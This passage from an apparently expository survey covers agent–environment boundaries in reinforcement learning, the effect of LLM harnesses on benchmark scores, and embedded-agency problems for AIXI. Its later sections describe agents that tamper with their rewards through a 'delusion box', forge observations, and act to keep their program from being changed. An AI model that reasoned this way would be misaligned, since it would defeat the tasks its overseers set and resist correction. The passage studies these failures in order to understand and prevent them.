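Here $v(\hat\pi)$ and $v^*$ are the expected rewards of the learned policy and the optimal policy. The term $\epsilon$ bounds how much worse the chosen function fits than the best one in the class, and it shrinks with more data. The term $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the mean squared distance from $Q^*$ to the nearest function in $\mathcal F$. The constant $C$ is large if the recorded data rarely include some action.

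Two contexts, A and B, occur equally often. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The class $\mathcal F$ contains only the constant function 0.5. There is one action, so $C=1$, and data is unlimited, so $\epsilon=0$.

If A and B count as different states, $Q^*$ is 1 in A and 0 in B. The constant 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 in each, so $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}=0.25$ and the theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least $0.5-2\sqrt{0.25}=-0.5$. This bound is uninformative because rewards are never negative. If the boundary is moved so that the environment merges A and B before the learner sees anything, there is only one context. Its reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so $Q^*$ is 0.5, which is in the class. The approximation error is then 0, and the same theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5.

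The two problems are indistinguishable to the learner, which fits the same constant to the same rewards and earns 0.5 on average in both. Jiang acknowledges that the learner could not have done worse with only one action, but the example is meant to show that the analysis is inconsistent, not that the learner is weak. A sharper theorem of the same kind wouldn't remove the inconsistency, because any bound whose guarantee weakens when $Q^*$ lies outside the class will guarantee less than 0.5 under the first boundary.

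### What depends on the boundary

Changing what the state includes can change both the optimal policy and the optimal value. Suppose a program calls heads or tails on a simulated coin toss and earns 1 for a correct call. If the state excludes the computer's random number generator, no policy averages more than 0.5. If the state includes the generator's internal settings, which determine the toss, the optimal policy earns 1 every time. The policy "always call heads" still averages 0.5, and anyone can check this by running it many times, without deciding what counts as a state.

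Jiang generalises both observations. The boundary does not affect the expected return of a fixed policy from the start distribution, but it does affect the optimal policy, that policy's value, and the functions that give a policy's value in each state. "Optimal" means best among all policies that can use the state, so moving the boundary changes which policies the theorist compares the learner with, even though the learner does not change.

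The Bellman error also depends on the boundary. $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\,\big|\,s,a\,\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. The Bellman error of a candidate function measures how far it is from satisfying this equation. Since the expectation is conditional on the state, it depends on which situations count as the same state. In the example of the two contexts, the constant 0.5 has a Bellman error of zero if A and B are one state and an error of 0.5 in each if they are two. Sutton and Barto's textbook uses several carefully built examples to show that no amount of data reveals the Bellman error of a single function. Jiang considers this obvious once one sees the dependence, because the data don't determine the boundary.

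The coin toss illustrates an extreme that exists for every reinforcement learning problem, which Jiang calls "boundary 0". The modeller draws all the random numbers the run needs before it begins and puts them in the initial state, so every later transition is deterministic. Deterministic problems have simple algorithms that converge reliably, but moving the boundary this way usually doesn't make those algorithms useful, because their target would be the $Q^*$ of an agent that knows the outcome of every random event in advance. If a learner sees only the screen, its function class usually contains nothing close to that $Q^*$.

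### A guarantee that does not depend on the boundary

Jiang's remedy is to let theorems refer to states and actions only through the numbers that functions in $\mathcal F$ assign to them, and only in averages over data that the system could produce in ordinary operation. These numbers are the same wherever the analyst puts the shrinking step.

For the one-step problem, he replaces $Q^*$ with a function $f^*$ in the class that meets two conditions. First, under every policy that the class can generate, the average of $f^*$ must equal the average reward. Second, the excess squared error of any other function in the class over $f^*$ must equal that function's mean squared distance from $f^*$. The constant 0.5 meets both conditions whether A and B are separate or merged, so the new theorem guarantees 0.5 under either boundary.

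The method can fail without the second condition. Suppose the reward is exactly 0.5 in both contexts, and the class contains one function with values 1 and 0 and another with the value 0.6 in both. The first function is right on average, but its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the second. The regression therefore picks the second, which is wrong on average.

Jiang then extends the analysis to Fitted Q-Iteration, an algorithm that repeats this kind of regression over many steps and is often regarded as the prototype of the deep networks that learned to play Atari games. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In every round, the algorithm adds the recorded reward to the discounted value that the previous round's function assigns to the best action in the next state. It then fits a new function to these sums. The classical analysis assumes that applying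 the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Jiang asks only that the class contain, for each function $f$, a function that meets his two conditions for the sums computed from $f$. He proves that repeating this replacement settles on a function $f^*$, which then serves in place of $Q^*$. After $k$ rounds, the learned policy satisfies

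$$v(\hat\pi)\;\ge\; v(\pi_{f^*})-\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\sqrt{C\epsilon}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^{k}V_{\max}\right)$$

where $\pi_{f^*}$ is the policy that follows $f^*$ and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, a hundred rounds reduce the second term to about 0.0005 of $V_{\max}$, but the first multiplies $\sqrt{C\epsilon}$ by 200. The bound compares the learner with a policy from its own class, so it no longer competes with an agent that can see the random number generator.

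The theorem shows that, for this algorithm, we can place the boundary anywhere within a wide range without affecting the result. It does not show that a theory can do without a boundary, because the theorem itself refers to actions, rewards and policies, and the class $\mathcal F$ determines what the learner can distinguish. Every boundary Jiang considers also leaves the computation of the policy outside the game, so events in the game cannot damage the processor.

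Jiang does not want theorists to discard boundary-dependent analyses, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier. He aimed to show that an invariant alternative is feasible and to add some exact results to a vague conceptual debate.

### Realizability and natural data

Realizability may hold under one boundary and fail under another. Jiang proves that no test on ordinary data can determine, in general, whether it holds.

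His proof extends the two-context example to very many equally likely contexts. The class again contains only the constant 0.5. In one world, the reward is a fresh toss of a fair coin each time. In the other, a coin tossed beforehand for each context permanently fixes that context's reward at 0 or 1. The constant is exactly right in the first world and wrong by 0.5 in every context of the second. But as long as no context appears twice in the data, both worlds produce a list of contexts with random zeros and ones beside them. With a thousand records and a billion contexts, the chance of any repetition is about 1 in 2,000, so a learner can do barely better than guess which world produced the data.

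Seeing the same context twice would help tell the worlds apart, since only the first world can give it two different rewards. A simulator allows this because the researcher can return to an earlier state and run it again. However, what counts as the same state also depends on the boundary. Copying the computer's entire memory restores the random number generator too, so every repetition gives the same outcome. Replaying the observations and actions from the start restores only what the player saw and did. The test's answer therefore holds only for the boundary that the reset method assumes.

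The conditions in Jiang's invariant analysis are averages over ordinary data, so anyone can estimate them by sampling. Checking them for every function in a large class would still take a lot of computation.

### Demonstrations from an expert who sees more

The boundary also matters when one agent learns by imitating another. Suppose a player's early choices set the probability $p$, between 0.5 and 1, that a coin will land heads. At the end, the player calls the coin and earns 1 for being right. A player who can't see the coin should make $p$ as large as possible and call heads. An expert who can see the coin earns 1 whatever $p$ is, so the expert has no reason to prefer one early choice over another.

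Recordings of this expert contain no information about how to raise $p$. Giving more weight to the highest-reward demonstrations doesn't help either, since they all earn 1. Jiang uses this kind of construction to show that optimal demonstrations can be completely useless to a learner whose boundary discards more information than the expert's.

The case is deliberately extreme, but something similar can happen in practice. Researchers have trained networks to play Atari games by imitating a search procedure that tries many continuations from the current state. The procedure usually returns to that state by restoring a copy of the emulator's memory, including the random number generator. The network's only input is the screen, so the search may demonstrate moves that are good only for a player who knows what comes next.

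### Boundaries that shift as control grows

In Jiang's examples, the boundary moves only in the analyst's description. Gupta considers boundaries that shift as the agent gains control and understanding of its environment, and uses these shifts to define what it means to build knowledge and to relate reinforcement learning to planning.

For example, a robot vacuum with slipping wheels at first has to observe how far each motor command moves it. Once it has learned to correct for the slip, "move ten centimetres" can itself be an action, and the robot can plan a route from such moves without checking each one.

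Under Sutton and Barto's criterion, only a change in control moves the boundary, whereas Gupta also mentions understanding. The two views are compatible in this example because knowing about the slip matters only through the control it makes possible. The example also doesn't require the channels to change during the run. The new action is a sequence of old motor commands, so the original interface can stay in place while a second description of the robot, with larger actions, also becomes usable.

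### The harness of a language model

The same question now arises in practice when people evaluate AI systems. A language model takes in text, produces more text, and retains nothing between calls. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that manages its context, tools and memory. It determines which text reaches the model, much as the shrinking step determines which pixels reach the Atari network, and it turns the model's output into actions.

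Researchers place the harness on different sides of the boundary. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that turns a stateless model into a functional agent, which makes it part of the agent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's internal parameters as the policy and its actions as mainly the words it generates, so the boundary is at the model and the harness is outside it. Sutton and Barto's rule would usually put the harness outside too, because a model can't change its harness at will.

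Moving the boundary changes how we describe the system's memory. If the harness is part of the agent, notes that the model writes for itself are the agent's memory. If the harness is part of the environment, writing a note is an action and reading it later is an observation. The system remembers equally well under either description. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, 2026) argues that an environment can function as a reinforcement learning agent's memory, and reports evidence that agents can store memory outside themselves in spatial tasks.

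### One model, two harnesses

Memory made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives the model's results with two harnesses on a set of games the organisation does not publish in full. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long conversations instead of letting them overflow. The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

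| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two best scores come from different reasoning settings. At equal settings, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 percentage points at "max" to over 80 at "low". The Provider Adapter was 34% to 60% cheaper, depending on the setting. How much Astra gains from thinking longer also depends on the harness. The reasoning setting changes the score by 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the Provider Adapter.

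ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like comparison, because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well a model does with the context-management features its own developer built for it. ARC Prize will report both figures in future, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes the two harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

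OpenAI had already argued that the common interface put its models at a disadvantage. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that the interface matters. The same interface may not affect every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and a model trained to write everything down in its messages would presumably lose less when the harness discards its private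 reasoning.

Jiang kept the system fixed and moved the boundary, whereas in these comparisons ARC Prize changed the system. The change can be described as one agent facing two environments, if the boundary is at the model, or as two agents facing the same games, if the boundary encloses the harness. Both descriptions fit all twelve scores, so the scores can't determine which is right. The gap in scores shows that "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete until someone specifies the harness. It isn't evidence that the boundary is arbitrary, since anyone would expect a player to do better if it can remember its earlier reasoning.

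There is also an outer boundary that nobody disputes, where moves enter the game and images come out, whichever harness is running. ARC Prize measures efficiency at this boundary by counting moves. At "max" with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. If Astra's actions were the words it generates, as Li and colleagues propose, counting its actions would mean counting words rather than moves, and it isn't clear what the corresponding count for a human would be.

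Tools also complicate the comparison with humans. In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so ARC Prize attributes the results from this harness to the model and its tools together.

### Other studies that hold the model fixed

Changing the harness can matter more than the improvements developers announce between models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own tool. The difference is 9.5 points, while papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful progress.

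*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds and found that the scaffold affected token use more than the score. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same amount in all three. Two of the scaffolds also gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used, which crashed the grader in 13 trials.

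It is less clear whether changing the scaffold changes which model scores highest. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and finished last under another, and changing a single setting moved its score by up to 0.267. But each combination had only 15 tasks and one trial, so a change of 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) summarises a much larger comparison by Ndzomga, which covered 33 scaffolds and over 70 model configurations. In that comparison, changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking stable.

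Small changes can affect performance. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) took an agent built on OpenAI's Codex and replaced one instruction, to keep working until it had finished, with another, to stop and report when it was unsure. No human read the reports, and a script replied with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue. The average score on ARC-AGI-3 still rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four configurations. Scores on a set of mazes rose in seven of eight comparisons, while scores on command-line tasks changed slightly in both directions.

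Rodionov then moved a single decision from the model to the script. The game's description already included the instruction to restart a level after losing it, but in the new version the script restarted the level automatically. The change closed roughly 34 to 60% of the gap to an agent designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov counts both the model and the script as parts of the agent, so the decision stayed inside the agent. If the agent is only the model, the decision moved into the environment. The gains in game score came with higher inference costs, and the experiments don't separate the effect of better organisation from that of more computation.

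*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Jiang's procedure because it takes a fixed set of results and changes what they are used to measure. Using data from 22 benchmarks and 30,859 runs, it compares how reliably benchmarks rank complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, and how reliably they rank the models alone. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things ranked, ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models.

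The difference comes largely from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. Write $\sigma_M^2$ for the variance between models and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ for the variance due to this fit. With unlimited tasks and $n$ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n}$$

If the two variances are equal and there are two scaffolds, the reliability is 2/3. When complete systems are ranked, the fit between model and scaffold is part of what the ranking should capture, so $\sigma_{MA}^2$ counts as signal and the reliability approaches 1. The first figure is the right one for comparing models, and the second for choosing a system to deploy.

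The nine benchmarks from one of Hardy and colleagues' two data sources used only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates of fit are uncertain. The researchers calculate that even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097 when the small number of scaffolds is the main source of uncertainty.

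## When the environment can alter the agent, its memory or its reward

Physical events can change the machine that runs the agent, whereas redrawing the boundary between agent and environment changes only the description. A falling shelf can crush the processor that computes the policy, a power cut can erase the machine's memory, and a loose wire can deliver false rewards. The standard loop excludes these events because its environment can affect the agent only by sending it percepts.

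### The anvil problem

Suppose engineers install AIXI in a robot and leave an anvil in the room. AIXI has never observed what happens when an anvil lands on its processor, so it may drop the anvil on it to find out. Researchers call this the anvil problem.

The problem arises from the form of AIXI's hypotheses. Each one is a function $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ that returns percepts for any actions it is given. Such a function can describe an anvil, a crushed box and a dark camera, but not the end of AIXI's own calculation, because that calculation is outside what the function covers. When AIXI computes the value of dropping the anvil, it still maximises over its actions at every later step, including those after the impact.

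AIXI could still anticipate some harm. Its class of environments includes one that, once the anvil has landed, ignores all actions and returns a reward of 0 forever. An AIXI that gave this environment enough weight would leave the anvil alone. But the evidence for it arrives too late. Until the impact, this environment predicts the same percepts as one in which the box is an ordinary object. If singling out the box adds ten bits to the program, the first environment starts with about a thousandth of the second's weight, and no observation changes that ratio until the anvil falls.

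Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn more generally that an agent may tend toward very risky behaviour if it doesn't recognise that outside forces can alter its computer or memory. These arguments are plausible but not formally proven. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent, found none, and so wrote *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* with Hutter.

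Engineers could also lower the reward whenever a sensor detects strain on the casing. AIXI could then learn to avoid strain, much as people learn from pain, without any hypothesis about its processor. This works when damage begins mildly, but not when the first blow destroys the machine.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016 that AIXI can already represent its own death, as the probability missing from a semimeasure. On their interpretation, the shortfall after history $h$ and action $a$,

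$$1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha),$$

is the probability that the agent dies and receives no further percept. AIXI's formula treats death as a reward of 0 at every later step.

Whether this makes AIXI cautious depends on the numbers the designer assigns to rewards. A robot vacuum that receives 0.05 per step for ten steps collects 0.50, and one that dies at once collects 0, so the robot avoids the anvil. If every run lasts ten steps, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers each policy's total by 10 and leaves their ranking unchanged. But if the robot can die, cleaning now totals −9.5 and immediate death still totals 0, so the same formula selects the anvil.

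AIXI also treats survival as evidence, so the longer it survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving. For example, after a hundred steps without dying, an environment with a 1% risk of death at each step has only 37% of its original weight relative to a safe one. This confidence is reasonable for actions AIXI has often taken, but its survival gives it no information about actions it has never tried, such as dropping an anvil on itself.

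Missing probability means that some of AIXI's hypotheses do allow its percepts to end. But it gives AIXI no reason to associate that end with a particular box. It also doesn't cover partial damage, because an agent whose faulty processor keeps making it choose bad actions still receives percepts.

### Learning from interference

Another reply considers partial damage. Suppose technicians pass a current through the processor, and the robot turns right although AIXI's formula selects left. The history now contains an action that AIXI did not choose. AIXI's definition doesn't determine what the agent should do next, because it specifies behaviour only on histories that the agent's own choices can produce.

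One way to extend the definition is to take the recorded actions at face value. AIXI then treats its past mistakes as if someone else had made them, and plans as if it will control every action from now on. Because its hypotheses explain only percepts, it can't learn from the mistakes why they happened. It learns how the room responds to right turns, but nothing about its own processor.

The alternative is to ignore the recorded actions and recompute, from the stored percepts alone, what AIXI would have chosen at each step. The robot's history then pairs an intended left turn with a camera image of a right turn. Because this mismatch is part of how the environment responds to the action, a hypothesis can explain it with the rule that "left" produces a right turn while the current is on. If the technicians repeat the experiment 20 times, a hypothesis that predicts every swap gains a factor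 of $2^{20}$ over one that treats the turns as coin tosses, which is enough to offset a program 20 bits longer.

For a single step, write $f(a'\mid a)$ for the probability that interference changes the intended action $a$ into $a'$. The environment that the agent in effect faces is

$$\mu_f(e\,\|\,a)=\sum_{a'}f(a'\mid a)\,\mu(e\,\|\,a').$$

Over many steps, $f$ may also depend on the history. The recomputing agent, subject to interference $f$ in environment $\mu$, receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI in $\mu_f$. If $f$ is computable, $\mu_f$ is in AIXI's class of environments, so the agent handles the interference as well as AIXI handles any other environment in that class.

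The argument for extending this to the anvil is informal. An agent with a good model of how currents and light knocks corrupt its actions would presumably expect a heavy blow to corrupt them permanently. It would then avoid the anvil, even though it still has no hypothesis in which the processor produces its choices.

This is the more informative of the two replies, because it identifies evidence AIXI could collect before a fatal accident. The reply relies on engineers to disturb the machine reversibly before it can seriously harm itself. It also assumes that the hardware carries out AIXI's formula almost exactly. A real approximation sometimes chooses badly because it runs out of computing time, and a later recalculation might classify those choices as interference too. It isn't clear what such an agent would conclude about the value of a faster processor.

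### Programs that the world can rewrite

Orseau and Ring change the formula itself so that an agent can modify its own program and the environment can read it. Their paper on self-modification and mortality, published in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), poses a dilemma called the Simpleton Gambit. A scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy for ever but only as intelligent as a stone, with a small chance that it will go wrong.

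An agent that maximises reward resolves the dilemma by comparing expected rewards, and its intelligence matters only as a means of obtaining them. Suppose the operation succeeds with probability $p$ and then yields a reward of 1 at every step, while failure yields 0. The agent should accept if $p$ exceeds the average reward it expects without the operation. For example, an agent that expects 0.6 should accept a 61% chance of success.

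An agent that can modify itself in this way is mortal in a particular sense: it can reach a state in which its program no longer maximises its utility, even if the hardware keeps running. (A utility function assigns a number to each history, and the latest reward is one example.)

In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment write the agent's program as well as read it. At each step the environment returns an observation $o$ and a program $c$, which will choose the next action. The value of an action $a$ after history $h$ is

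$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,\,c}\rho(o,c\mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\,\big]$$

where $\rho$ gives the agent's probabilities, $h'$ is the extended history, $u$ is utility and $w$ is the weight on that step. The important term is $c(h')$, the action that the program then in place will choose. AIXI's formula has a maximum in that position, whereas this agent predicts what its possibly altered program will do. It can therefore consider a hypothesis in which a firmware update replaces its policy overnight.

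In Ring and Orseau's model, an infinitely fast external device runs the program, so the environment can rewrite the program but can't break the device or slow it down. Ring and Orseau thus drop the assumption that the world cannot alter the policy, but still assume that something outside the world computes it.

They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its program matches the original. Even this agent can fall into a trap. An environment might delete the program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restore it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the environment later stops deleting the program.

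### Memory that the environment can edit

An agent that recomputes its past choices needs an accurate record of its percepts. A physical robot stores that record on a disk, which other parts of the world can alter. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study this problem separately by assuming that the agent's program cannot be altered. At each step, the environment supplies the agent's entire memory, which the agent treats as the true history even though it may not match what happened.

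An agent can easily detect some forged memories by running its own policy on the remembered observations and checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. If it wouldn't have, the memory is false. This test works only if the agent's program has not changed, because an earlier program might have chosen differently.

An environment can alter an agent's memory undetected even if the agent checks that the recorded actions are ones it would have taken. Suppose that every ten steps, the environment deletes the last five steps from the memory and replaces the last remaining observation with a different one. The remaining actions still pass the check, because each depends only on what came before it. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the memory 100 times, and the agent remembers about 500 steps. The environment has also seen how the agent responds to two versions of the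 same situation, without the agent being able to tell.

An agent with a reliable clock would detect the missing steps, so Orseau and Ring ask whether an environment can deceive an agent that knows exactly how many steps have passed. They find that it can deceive two kinds of agent.

- A prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation correctly, makes only finitely many mistakes in a computable environment and then settles into predictable behaviour. The environment can work out what the agent would have done in a world that always shows 0 and in one that always shows 1. It can then switch the agent's memory between the two histories at every step, for ever.
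- A reinforcement-learning agent such as AIXI stops exploring in some environments. Its behaviour then becomes predictable too, and the same deception works.

A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, is harder to deceive. Suppose an environment could always predict the agent's next action. A second environment could then behave identically after the predicted action and differently after any other. The agent would never distinguish the two, which would contradict an earlier proof that it eventually learns its environment. Orseau and Ring therefore argue, but do not claim to prove, that forgeries consistent with the policy and the clock can occur only finitely often. One gap in the argument is that an environment might transform a true history into a convincing false one without predicting any actions.

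Encryption would help only in environments where the agent can write to its own memory.

Editable memory also changes which policies are best. In the standard loop, some deterministic policy is as good as any random one. Suppose that a robot can turn left or right and that the environment resets its memory to the same contents after each turn. The environment records the robot's second turn, and from then on gives a reward of 1 for the opposite turn and 0 for the same turn. A deterministic policy always makes the same turn from the same memory, so it never gets a reward. A robot that tosses a coin to choose each turn gets the reward half the time. AIXI is deterministic, so it would get no reward here, however much computing power it had.

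An agent designed with forgery in mind can't even assume that it knows what time it is. It has a memory $m$ and needs to judge which environments might have produced it, and when. For environments that ignore the agent's actions, Orseau and Ring propose the probability

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $q_t$ is the memory it produces at step $t$, and the weights $\gamma_t$ on the time steps add up to $\Gamma$. If these weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an environment that always produces $m$ contributes its full prior weight, and one that produces $m$ only at the third step contributes an eighth. No distribution can spread probability evenly over infinitely many steps, so an agent without a clock has to assume that it is probably near the start of its run.

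Adding actions leads to a regress. To judge how it reached its present memory, the agent must know how it acted from earlier memories, and those actions depended on what it expected to do next. Orseau and Ring avoid this by giving every action sequence of the same length equal weight. They concede that there may be no canonical way to assign such probabilities. AIXI's prior already depends on the choice of reference machine, and their proposal also requires choosing time weights.

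### The delusion box

Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent's control because a reward the agent controlled wouldn't define a task. Ring and Orseau examine what happens when a capable agent gains that control. They add a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, a command to the world and a program for the box. The world's response passes through this program before it reaches the agent. A robot vacuum could program the box to replace every dust reading with the maximum.

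They compare four agents that share AIXI's general design and differ in what they maximise and in how they weight future steps.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Yes | It can set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Yes | It can write the observations that satisfy the goal |
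| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Yes | It can supply itself with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Hypotheses ruled out | Not consistently | Observations it wrote itself tell it nothing new about the world |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would earn without using the box. Using it is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world that has no box. The agent therefore uses the box as soon as

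$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

A vacuum that earns 0.05 per step needs to be only 51% sure, while one that already earns 0.9 must be 91% sure because it has less to gain.

The goal-seeking agent can require even less confidence. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if it needs five steps to reach the goal in the world and one step to forge the observations, it will prefer forging when the probability that the forgery will work is above 1/16. This agent has no reward channel to corrupt, but its fixed utility function takes observations as input, and the agent can write those. Removing the reward signal therefore doesn't solve the problem.

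Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as designed, and that it may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports the first claim better than the second. A knowledge-seeking agent stays in contact with the world because it values only knowledge of the world. A vacuum designed this way would have no built-in reason to clean a floor, and it might take its owner's furniture apart to see how it is made. Designers could more easily assign a task to the agents that use the box. Much of the analysis is also informal, and the result about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns an ideal version that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

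The box becomes more dangerous when the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the program either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 for as long as it stays intact, so the optimal reinforcement-learning agent is equivalent to the survival agent. It no longer needs to do the task, but it still has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its program.

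This equivalence depends on the simpleton's reward. In the Simpleton Gambit, the altered agent receives the maximum reward forever, so a reward-maximising agent has no reason to protect its intelligence.

The prediction-seeking agent has to block out the world to make its observations predictable, but then it can't see threats to its program. A goal-seeking agent may have a similar problem. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the delusion box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, but survival alone isn't enough, since an intact agent can still fail to learn anything.

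### Tampering with the reward

An agent tampers with its reward when it increases the reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task. Later work has clarified which designs give an agent an incentive to do this. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of a modification and uses the current utility function to evaluate the future.

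Suppose a vacuum's utility function measures the amount of dust it removes, and the vacuum can replace this function with one that always returns 1. If it evaluates the future with the new function, the replacement looks perfect. If it uses the current function but doesn't foresee that its behaviour will change, it is indifferent between keeping and replacing the function, and may replace it by accident. If it uses the current function and foresees the change, which are Everitt's two conditions, it predicts that it would sit still and remove no dust after the replacement, so it keeps its current function.

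These conditions protect the function but not necessarily the information that goes into it. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent never changes its goal, yet it uses the delusion box. In later formal work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish cases where the agent changes the reward function from cases where it corrupts the function's inputs, and they propose design principles for each. The second kind is harder to exclude for a robot vacuum, because its designer has to define utility over the dust on the floor, while the robot has access only to sensor readings. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard describes agents that learn models of how they calculate future value, and he proposes a way to use this framework to avoid corruption of the source of rewards.

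## Treating actions as products of the same world as percepts

AIXI's hypotheses take actions as inputs, so none of them can represent a fault that affects both what a robot does and what it senses. The most direct fix is to let each hypothesis produce the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this fix, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Other researchers had usually assumed, often implicitly, that it would fail.

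### One prior for the whole history

Joint AIXI treats the history as a single sequence, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, and applies Solomonoff's predictor to it. Each hypothesis $\lambda$ is a program that generates the whole sequence, possibly with the help of random bits, so it gives a probability to every action as well as to every percept. The joint mixture is

$$\rho(h_t)=\sum_\lambda w_\lambda\,\lambda(h_t)$$

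where the weights $w_\lambda$ again favour shorter programs. The formula has no double bar, because every symbol in the history now has a probability.

To choose an action, the agent needs to know how likely each percept is after each possible action. Joint AIXI gets this from ordinary conditional probability:

$$\rho(e_t\mid h_{t-1}a_t)=\frac{\rho(h_{t-1}a_te_t)}{\rho(h_{t-1}a_t)}$$

It then plans as AIXI does, but it uses these probabilities for the percepts.

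The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, even if its model predicts a different one. If the model gives a left turn a probability of 70% but a right turn has the higher expected reward, the agent turns right. The predicted probabilities of actions matter only because they change the weights of the hypotheses.

### Independent weights for policy and environment

Predicting one's own actions does not by itself remove the separation. Consider a mixture over pairs, each made up of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, with weight $2^{-K(\pi)}2^{-K(\nu)}$. If $\pi(a\,\|\,e)$ is the probability that the policy produces the actions $a$ when it receives the percepts $e$, the mixture factorises:

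$$\sum_{\pi,\nu}2^{-K(\pi)}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\pi(a\,\|\,e)\,\nu(e\,\|\,a)=\Big(\sum_\pi 2^{-K(\pi)}\pi(a\,\|\,e)\Big)\Big(\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(e\,\|\,a)\Big)$$

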